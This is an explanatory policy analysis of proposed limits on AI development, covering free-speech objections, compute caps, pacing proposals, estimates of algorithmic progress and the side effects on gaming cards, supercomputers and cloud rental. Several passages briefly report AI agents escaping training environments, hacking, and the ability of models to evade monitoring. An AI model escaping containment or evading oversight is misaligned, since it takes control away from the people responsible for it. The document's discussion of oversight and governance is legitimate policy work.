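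Montana's right is not absolute. A 10% chance that everyone dies would surely count as a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over whether a particular restriction was necessary and narrow enough. At 0.01%, a government might struggle to show a compelling interest. A state law also can't override a federal statute or a treaty, so courts would test a national ban against the US Constitution instead.

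In the United States, the main dispute is about free speech. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (2026), Preston Byrne, a lawyer who represents clients against internet regulators, argues that Americans generally have a constitutional right to write software unless they intend to commit or assist a crime. He was attacking a milder plan than a ban, in which AI companies would slow down together and admit outside evaluators. In *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom defends a different claim, that what an AI system writes is speech and not conduct.

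Peter Salib's *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) replies that nobody with constitutional rights is communicating when a chatbot answers a question, because the system has no rights and neither its maker nor its user has thought of the answer or endorsed it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that some code expresses a programmer's ideas, but argues that safety rules for the most advanced models are very unlikely to interfere with protected speech.

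Neither reply applies to scientific papers. A researcher who describes a new training method is telling other people something, even if they could use it to build a forbidden system. The rights objection is therefore stronger against limits on research and publication than against a cap on large training runs. Supporters say they need those limits to keep a cap from extending to home computers. To answer the objection, they would have to show that a narrower rule could not achieve this.

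## The case for limits on the largest developers only

Very few companies can pay for the largest training runs. Some people who want to restrain AI would regulate only those companies, without restricting research or small computers. Such a rule largely avoids the rights objection, since students could still run their experiments and publish the results. But it gives less protection, because a dangerous system might one day need less computing power than the rule covers.

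Some of these plans ban training above a limit. Others would slow the leading companies without stopping them, an approach people in the industry call pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, and finds pacing more promising. He admits that nobody has yet settled what pacing means or how to enforce it.

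### Caps on computing power

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes one of the highest caps. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) calls for a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and on AI systems that run at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The training limit is a thousand times MIRI's, and a run of that size would cost about a billion dollars at the price MIRI gives. The running limit equals the full rated output of about 100,000 H100s. Such a law would barely affect universities and small firms, apart from the security features Aguirre wants in specialised AI chips.

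Aguirre's cap might not have affected the leading companies in 2026 either. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic had disclosed in December that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that the strongest models had probably used more. He guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027. If those guesses are right, the cap would permit every Claude model now in use and start to restrict Anthropic next year. It would have little effect on bystanders, but it would do nothing about systems like the ones that Sanders' office cited for escaping and hacking.

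A lower cap affects many more people, even without a research ban. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, and a co-author drafted a treaty with its main limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as MIRI's. It does not forbid research or publication, but it prohibits developing, possessing and using systems above the limit, so anyone running one today would have to stop. MIRI's draft, by contrast, lets people keep the models they have.

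The treaty also requires anyone who develops or uses a system above 10²¹ FLOP to show that they follow safety rules. A single H100 running at its full rated speed could perform that many operations in 12 days, so a university laboratory with one such chip could come under the treaty.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the controls into chips and their supply chain. It calls this a "Pause Button" and mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible first ceiling. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, or not run at all without a current licence. Governments would keep a global register of chips, sellers would check their customers' identities, and regulators could limit chip production.

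This plan doesn't restrict research either, but a production quota would make chips scarcer and more expensive for every buyer, including hospitals and weather services. Locks inside the chips would affect every owner of that type of chip, even those who never train an AI model. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of the hardware features are not ready for use.

### Limits on pace and ability

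Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can make it safe. He would instead slow down the leading companies.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the legislation the CEO wants. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its release, internal use or training. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. A "speed limit" would stop AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement, and another rule would moderate the pace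 of the whole industry.

These rules would leave academic research, home computers and most cloud customers alone. But Amodei would combine them with strong export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on Chinese remote access to data centres, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Those measures are less selective. A Chinese climate scientist who rents GPUs abroad could lose access along with the AI companies, and a broad rule on distillation could apply to students who train small models on a large one's output. Officials could also misuse the power to block models, as Noble and McSherry think the Trump administration did with its export order against Anthropic. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

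On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that such limits would preserve human control while development continues. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would monitor the companies or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An agreement among a few companies would barely burden outsiders, but without monitoring or penalties it might not restrain the companies much.

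OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the common yardstick. Testers give the model text it has not seen before and record the probability *p* it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every actual token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while a better model that gives each one a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

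Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit doesn't loosen as methods improve, because a developer who reaches a perplexity of 8 with a tenth of the usual compute has still reached 8. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, who prefers perplexity to compute alone because much recent progress seems to come from greater efficiency. Regulators would also test models instead of counting chips, which would spare people who own chips for other purposes.

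Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in this one, perplexity. It reflects only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the model for solving problems or writing working code.

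OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 to 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also thinks companies could make their perplexity figures look worse while barely reducing their models' real ability. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also worries that companies held at the limit would spend the time finding better ways to train.

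Kaplan would therefore also track how capable finished models are overall, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Testers would need more access to the leading companies to do this, but would have no additional reason to inspect anyone else.

### Restraint by one company and by many

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint by a single developer from restraint by several together. Both leading companies have recently tried the first kind. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, and OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. Neither decision restricted anyone outside the company.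 But a developer that slows down alone gains only as much time as its lead allows, and once it falls behind, the others continue to create the danger.

Joint restraint can last longer, but Carlsmith thinks it brings larger dangers. A body strong enough to hold every country to a limit could concentrate power, and a badly designed agreement could give authoritarian states an advantage. He is more hopeful about national laws. Governments already demand detailed safety cases for nuclear power and commercial flight, and he thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to prove at least as much to a neutral party. No equivalent authority exists between countries, and he isn't sure creating one would be desirable even if it greatly reduced the risk from AI.

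Even so, an international limit may be easier to keep than people assume. Carlsmith imagines two countries that face a 50% chance of extinction if the first builds superintelligence, 60% if the second does, and 10% if neither rushes. The first country has good reason to rush if the second is rushing. But if the second holds back, rushing would raise the first country's risk from 10% to 50%, so it would probably do better to hold back too. Each country therefore wants to keep the agreement as long as it trusts the other to do so.

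That trust is easier to maintain when a limit covers a few large, visible data centres than when it covers thousands of laboratories, which favours a narrow limit. The model does not hold if one government considers the danger imaginary, because that government would rush ahead regardless of what the other did.

Carlsmith believes even a limited or temporary slowdown could make a significant difference. He also accepts that the available options might do more harm than good even while a serious risk remained.

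### How long a narrow limit lasts

As methods improve, smaller developers will be able to stay below the threshold and still match what once took a training run at the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect new methods to soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and want an expert panel to revise it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. If the panel kept lowering the threshold, the rule would cover medium-sized companies and then universities, as opponents of a ban predict.

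A government could also leave the cap where it is and prepare for what smaller developers will be able to do. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue for this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As training becomes cheaper, more people can afford to train a model with a given ability, but the largest developers can also train a more capable one for the same money, so they tend to discover new abilities first. If they look for dangers and share what they find, governments have time to build defences before those abilities spread.

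A cap shortens this warning, because the biggest spenders can't buy more compute while everyone else can. The table gives a rough idea of how fast that happens. It assumes that the largest developer trains at the cap from the start, that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets better methods at the same time. It also assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, as in Belrose's figures.

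| Smaller developer's budget, as a share of the largest developer's | Years behind when the cap begins | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| One-hundredth | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| One-thousandth | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Under Aguirre's cap, a developer with one-hundredth of the largest budget, or about $10 million, would start 3.3 years behind the leader and catch up by about one year for every five years the cap lasted. Without a cap, the gap would stay the same if both developers kept their spending constant.

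A warning of two or three years helps against misuse. If a leading model can find serious software flaws, for example, engineers can repair many of them before smaller developers have a model as good. The warning helps much less if the first system with a dangerous ability escapes from the company that built it, which is what worries MIRI most.

Supporters of a narrow limit can also reply that a short delay may be enough. The earlier example assumes that each year without stronger AI leads to 3 million deaths. If the risk of extinction is 10%, a one-year delay would save as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it had about a 0.4% chance of leading people to remove the danger. At a 1% risk, the necessary chance is about 4%. At Ball's 0.01%, even a delay that was certain to work would save only an expected 800,000 lives, fewer than the 3 million lost.

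The present plans may not delay superintelligence by a full year, though. Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the wait in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers kept using the previous AI model, which was almost as good. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. These estimates leave out Amodei's other proposals, including the rule on the pace of the whole industry, which could delay superintelligence further if someone works out how to apply it.

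Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei says AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. If Lifland is right about the time required, a compute cap on the largest developers would keep side effects small only at first. To remain effective for many years, the cap would have to cover smaller computers, or be joined by limits on the research that makes them sufficient for building dangerous AI.

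## Consumer graphics cards and home computers under a compute cap

A compute cap would at first affect almost no one with a gaming PC. The lowest limits proposed so far are equivalent to roughly 20 to 40 of the best gaming cards, more than almost any household owns. The limits might fall over time, because better training methods let fewer chips do the same work. Estimates of that improvement range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. A 16-chip limit that kept pace with it would fall to the equivalent of a single gaming card in a little over three years at the slower rate, or eleven months at the faster one.

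### What the limits would allow at first

The lowest proposed limits are the eight H100s on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the 16 H100-equivalents in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who say theirs might have to come down to eight. At full rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The times they would need to reach the draft's approval threshold and its outright prohibition are

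10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

Real runs are slower, but Scher and colleagues get the same times by assuming that developers use half of an H100's capacity and train with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. MIRI thinks somebody might notice a run that lasted two years.

The chip limit is low because the training limit is low. Aguirre's training cap is higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and 16 H100s would have to run for 2,000 years to exceed it. *Keep the Future Human* can therefore start the stricter checks at clusters that perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s.

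Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a top gaming card that went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, is officially rated at 419 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 0.42 of an H100. At that rating, it takes 19 cards to exceed eight H100-equivalents and 38 to exceed 16, the latter at a launch price of about $76,000. But the card runs at half its rated speed when it keeps running totals at the higher precision usual in training, and the H100 does not slow down. On that basis, it takes 76 cards to exceed 16 H100-equivalents. Most people own slower hardware. At MIRI's ratio of three to ten ordinary PCs per H100, 16 H100-equivalents is between 48 and 160 machines.

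Even these figures overstate how useful gaming cards are for AI. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for an H100, and it lacks the fast links that let data-centre chips work together. Scher and colleagues count only operations per second, which they consider more important than memory.

### When separate computers count as one cluster

The draft counts chips as a cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if the machines are networked to work on the same task. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits a second because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so gaming computers in different homes on a street, connected by ordinary broadband, would not count as a cluster.

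The other two tests cover more than the drafters probably intend. One of their examples of a covered cluster is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. An internet café or esports arena with 80 RTX 5090s also has its chips in one building. Folding@home networks volunteers' home computers to work on the same task, simulating proteins. Read literally, the draft would require both to move their chips into a monitored facility, which makes no sense for either. Its definition of an AI chip includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, so calling the cards gaming equipment wouldn't exempt them. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition to an annex, which could exempt such cases.

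Training spread over many small sites would weaken any limit based on the size of a cluster.

The head of the Coalition Technical Body could also lower the limit immediately for 30 days if they saw a security risk in waiting. The United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change after that. But a lower limit is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that even 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable". A government that cut the limit to two gaming cards would mostly have to rely on people to obey it.

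### How fast training methods improve

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from an existing formula for a model's loss *L*, the measure of prediction error introduced earlier:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. *E* is the loss that no model could remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra text. If a year's progress makes each parameter worth *x* old ones and each token worth *y* old ones, a developer needs only 1/*x* as many parameters and 1/*y* as many tokens for the same loss. Training compute therefore falls by a factor of *x* × *y*. For models from 2012 to 2023, that factor was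 about three, which halves the compute needed roughly every eight months.

Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) instead measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing ability falls after a model first shows it. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten common tests. For each of a series of scores on the index, he fitted a line through the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any model before them. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was about 60-fold. After considering other studies, Scher estimated a rate of about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

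The individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion under the full version of Scher's analysis, a critic suspected that two early models with wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high average. Scher removed both and got an average of 44-fold, with the median still at 16-fold. The critic accepted the correction but still thought the figures too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests. Their forecasts were fairly close, however. The critic forecast that the compute needed to match one recent model would fall about 13-fold over the following year, and Scher forecast 20-fold.

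*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a more recent review from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year. It also collects earlier results, including a 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and a follow-up by Ho and colleagues.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
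| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and other colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with an existing ability | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The ranges are 95% intervals in the first three rows and 80% intervals in the last two, and all include both threefold and tenfold. Lower figures still have support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three separate estimates of between threefold and fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Amodei.

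### Why the estimates differ

Catching up is easier than going first, because a later developer knows that the goal is reachable and can use distillation to copy much of a large model's ability into a small one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Scher deliberately counted such models. Ho and colleagues left them out of the main estimate in their 2025 study, because the models' low compute figures exclude the compute already used to train the larger model.

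The 2024 study also stopped just as reinforcement learning became important. According to one estimate collected by Epoch AI, training models to reason step by step brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Part of that gain comes from the extra computing a model does each time it answers a question, but a method that counts only training compute treats the whole gain as progress.

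The third explanation, which matters most for home computers, is that some improvements save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared a modern transformer with the older design it replaced. To reach the same loss, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress is like this, then much of it comes from a few old ideas that save more compute as companies build bigger computers, and a gaming card would gain much less from them. The experiments were tiny, though, and the researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to models trained with 10²³ FLOP. They estimated the improvement at that scale to be about 2.2-fold a year.

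The sixtyfold figure describes how quickly small developers can match what large ones have already done. Under a ban, the large developers would stop, so the small ones could only catch up with existing models. The faster rates apply if an existing model is already dangerous, but one of the slower rates is a better guide if the danger lies in a superintelligence that nobody has built.

### From 38 cards to one

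Regulators would have to divide the limit by the rate of progress each year to keep the same ability out of reach of unmonitored hardware. The table starts from 16 H100-equivalents, or 38 RTX 5090s. The last column assumes that restrictions on research slow progress to a tenth of its former speed, the upper end of Scher's guess for how much research effort would remain.

| Yearly improvement | Limit after one year | Time until the limit is one card | Same, with progress at a tenth of the speed |
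|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 13 cards | 3.3 years | 33 years |
| 10× | 4 cards | 19 months | 16 years |
| 60× | Less than 1 card | 11 months | 9 years |

If the card's lower speed rating is used, the limit would take about eight months longer to reach a single card at threefold progress, and two months longer at sixtyfold. An ordinary PC with a tenth of an H100's speed would stay under the limit for four and a half years at threefold progress and 15 months at sixtyfold.

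Gaming cards also get faster. If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, as in Belrose's figures, one card will match 16 H100s in about 13 years, even without better training methods. The recent pace has been slower. The RTX 5090 is 27% faster at this arithmetic than the RTX 4090, which came out 27 months earlier, and its launch price was 25% higher. At that pace, it would take 34 years for one card to match 16 H100s.

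Scher and colleagues think officials might later have to extend restrictions on AI chip research to research on consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently. People would keep the computers they own, but as a side effect, new graphics cards might improve more slowly for people who play games, edit video or design buildings.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a gentler approach from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for joint American and Chinese regulation of AI chips. Phones and laptops would not require a licence. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no one could do in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments could tax it, issue a limited number of tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign the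 chips so that they can't train AI. Astral Codex Ten expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s, unless AI itself causes an economic boom.

That timetable depends on methods as well as the number of laptops. If the compute needed for a model of today's ability falls threefold a year, the share of the world's computers needed would fall from 5–10% to roughly 0.1% in four years. The redesign might then have to come well before the mid-2030s.

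### Earlier limits on consumer cards

The United States has already restricted exports of a gaming card because of its potential use in AI. Export rules that the Commerce Department issued in October 2023 restricted sales to China of chips that score 4,800 or more. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores 15,840 on this scale, which Scher and colleagues also use, so the threshold is about 0.3 of an H100. The RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best gaming card, scores about 5,300.

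Nvidia responded with a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which had 11% fewer processing cores and scored just under the limit. Its next-generation version, the RTX 5090 D, kept all the cores that draw a game's graphics but did AI arithmetic 29% more slowly. After the US government began to restrict fast memory as well, Nvidia replaced the 5090 D in August 2025 with a model that had a quarter less memory.

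Chinese gamers lost little speed from these changes, which is encouraging for anyone who wants consumer chips that are bad at training AI. They paid more for a time, though. RTX 4090 prices jumped in China in late 2023 as buyers stocked up, and workshops there rebuilt gaming cards for AI servers. American prices also rose well above the $1,599 list price. The rules governed sales, not possession, so nobody had to search the homes of existing owners. A compute cap could work the same way as long as it covered only new hardware.

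Nvidia had less success with its other experiment, a limit on cryptocurrency mining. In February 2021, when miners were buying up graphics cards, the company released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum, to leave more cards for gamers. The next month Nvidia accidentally published a driver without the limit. It extended the limiter to other cards in May, but by May 2022 mining software could restore their full speed. Cards became easier to buy that year mainly because mining became unprofitable, and Ethereum stopped using mining altogether in September.

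A limiter for AI would be harder to design than one for mining. Mining repeats one distinctive calculation, which a card can detect. Modern games use small neural networks to sharpen their images, so a card that blocked all AI arithmetic would be worse for gaming. The limiter would have to let people run models but stop them from training large ones. Scher and colleagues point out that training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so it may be better to limit the speed of connections than the speed of arithmetic. Slower connections would not affect games that run on a single card.

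### Prices and supply

A cap would affect most buyers mainly by changing what shops sell. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls about 30% a year. If that is right, buyers would hardly notice the increase.

MIRI's draft goes further by letting the United States and China limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Whether this would affect gamers depends on an annex that has not been written. Scher and colleagues expect little spillover because an inspector can recognise today's AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. An RTX 5090 has these circuits but uses a different kind of memory. If officials counted it as an AI chip, it would have to share the quota with data-centre chips.

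Buyers in countries outside the agreement would do much worse. Under the draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips to these countries. They would also require authorisation for sales to these countries of any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which includes the processors in practically all recent phones and laptops. These restrictions would help make membership attractive, as Scher and colleagues intend, but they would also make people's access to ordinary laptops depend on whether their government had joined.

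Prices could also fall. AI companies compete with gamers for memory chips and factory time, so a ban that reduced AI companies' orders might leave more for everyone else. But if the law required monitoring only for people who owned more than a few cards, small developers would have a new reason to buy gaming cards, as cryptocurrency miners did in 2021, and that demand could raise prices. Nobody has estimated which effect would be larger.

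### Whether restrictions on research would stop the fall

All the long times in the last column of the table depend on restrictions that nobody has tried. Progress might slow even without them. A commenter in the forum discussion *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most algorithmic improvements depended on computing becoming cheaper, because researchers find them by trial and error and could not have afforded the trials otherwise. If so, a cap on chips would achieve much of what a research ban would, and governments could restrict less research. The evidence that the biggest gains appear only in large training runs supports this.

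Other evidence suggests that the restrictions would miss much of what drives AI progress. Epoch AI thinks that much of the recent progress, and perhaps most of it, came from better training data rather than better algorithms. Companies have cleaned up their text, paid experts to write examples and had existing models generate more. MIRI's draft covers methods of preparing data, but MIRI expects it to limit improvements in data only "to some extent". It is far easier to tell a journal not to print a new algorithm than to stop someone from cleaning up a collection of documents. Existing models would also remain available, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that people could study their inner workings to learn how to build more efficient systems that escape monitoring.

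As soon as a ban took effect, officials could begin testing, each year, the best model that anyone had trained with 10²² FLOP. If it were no better than the previous year's, the 16-chip limit could stay where it was, and home computers would be safe from it for decades. If each year's model matched one that had needed three times the compute a year earlier, the limit would be on course to fall to a single card within about three years.

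MIRI's draft provides for something similar, because inspectors would see every declared run above 10²² FLOP. But those runs may use only approved techniques, so they would show mainly that lawful methods had stopped improving. A group with a better method and a room full of gaming cards would have no reason to declare it. Governments would need to know what researchers were doing in private to find out whether the limit still worked. Barnett warns that governments may not be able to tell when they have passed the point of no return.

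## Supercomputers, cloud services, chip research and other sciences

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a 16-chip limit that few households would reach, but it lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of clusters above the limit. Universities, weather services, weapons laboratories and engineering companies use supercomputers, mostly to simulate physical systems. They could keep their machines, but officials would monitor the machines and could restrict how the chips operate.

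Frontier, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has more than 37,000 GPUs, rated together at about 14,500 H100-equivalents, or roughly 900 times the limit. It is less clear whether the limit covers computers without GPUs. The draft defines a covered cluster as a set of AI chips, which might exclude ordinary processors, but it would also have officials monitor any cluster above the limit that could be configured to train or run AI. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has a computer in Italy with about a million ordinary processor cores, which by a rough calculation is about nine times over the limit.

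Each government would have 120 days to send the Coalition Technical Body a register of its covered clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips and how they are connected. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. An institution that already keeps an inventory could manage this easily.

Repairs would be more of a nuisance. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved an AI chip, and the Technical Body would have to approve the move. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. If 3% of Frontier's GPUs failed each year, its operators would have to account for about three a day. They could return the failed GPUs in batches and keep more spares, which would cost money but wouldn't stop the research.

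Scher and colleagues don't think moving small clusters into shared facilities would be very onerous, because cloud customers already work remotely. Such a move would not suit LHCb, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN, which uses several hundred GPUs to sort data while particles are colliding. The detector produces terabytes of data every second, so the GPUs have to be close to it. CERN would need officials to accept its own building as a monitored facility.

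### What limits on chips would do to simulations

Inspectors would need to check that a supercomputer wasn't secretly training a language model. To make this easier, the draft lets the Technical Body limit the connections between chips, the speed of the chips and their memory, and the numerical precision of their arithmetic. None of these limits is automatic, and the draft gives no figures for them.

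Slower connections between processors would hamper many simulations as well as AI training. A typical weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks of grid cells and gives each processor one block. After every time step, each processor needs the latest values from the edges of the neighbouring blocks. If a cubic block is *n* cells long on each side, the processor updates *n*³ cells and exchanges about 6*n*² cells. With *n* = 100, it exchanges 6% as many cells as it updates. Spreading the same grid over eight times as many processors halves *n* and raises this to 12%.

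Suppose a forecast spends 80% of its running time calculating and 20% exchanging data. If officials cut the speed of the connections to a tenth, the forecast would take

0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times as long

A forecast that used to take an hour would take almost three, and would be partly out of date when it arrived. Simulations of the air around a whole aircraft, or of the particles inside an atomic nucleus, would slow down for the same reason. An engineer who tests a thousand small design changes in separate runs would see little slowdown, because the runs don't exchange data.

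A cap on a chip's arithmetic speed would often harm science less than a cap on its memory speed. Weather and fluid simulations may perform only one operation for every four bytes they read from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, enough for 0.84 trillion of these operations, but it can perform at least 34 trillion 64-bit operations in that time. Halving its arithmetic speed would therefore not slow such a program, while halving its memory speed would double the running time. The arithmetic cap would slow quantum chemistry more, because much of it consists of multiplying large matrices, as AI training does.

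The draft includes numerical precision because it is the best way to tell AI from other work. Developers mostly train AI with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, while simulations have traditionally used 64-bit numbers because rounding errors can build up over many steps. Even with its matrix circuits, an H100 does 64-bit arithmetic at a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. A chip restricted to 64-bit arithmetic would therefore be poor for AI but would run a traditional simulation as fast as before.

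But scientists have also been moving to lower precision. The European weather centre switched its forecasts to 32-bit numbers in 2021 and used the time it saved to add detail. Most simulations of protein movement rely on 32-bit numbers, and some particle physics programs use 16-bit numbers for part of the work. Chip makers are designing for the AI market. Nvidia's B300, which is newer than the H100, performs little more than a trillion 64-bit operations a second. A laboratory that bought B300s and then had to use 64-bit arithmetic would have a very slow supercomputer.

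Restricting chips to 64-bit arithmetic wouldn't be enough for the biggest machines. At full speed, 10,000 H100s restricted this way could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 17 days, so inspectors would have to check what the computer was doing.

The Technical Body could treat clusters differently according to how likely their owners were to use them for AI, which would help institutions that only run simulations. Fewer institutions now do only that, since weather services run AI forecasts alongside traditional ones. If officials decided that their own methods couldn't give enough assurance, the harshest provision would require the owner to switch the hardware off, with no exception for weather forecasting.

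### Renting computers from the cloud

Many scientists rent computing power instead of owning it. MIRI's draft would let them keep renting it, even in countries outside the agreement, as long as the chips were in a monitored facility. Existing rules give some idea of which customers such controls affect.

In 2009 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country. The bureau explains in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to close this gap. Its new rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

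Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will use their chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million on the export-control scale described earlier. This is about 758 H100s, or 47 times MIRI's limit. At full speed, that many H100s could reach MIRI's prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 days.

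The rule is meant to stop these companies from training advanced AI, according to the passage quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). But the threshold depends on the amount of computing power and where the customer is headquartered, not on how the customer uses the chips, so a Chinese carmaker that rents GPUs for crash simulations is treated the same as an AI company.

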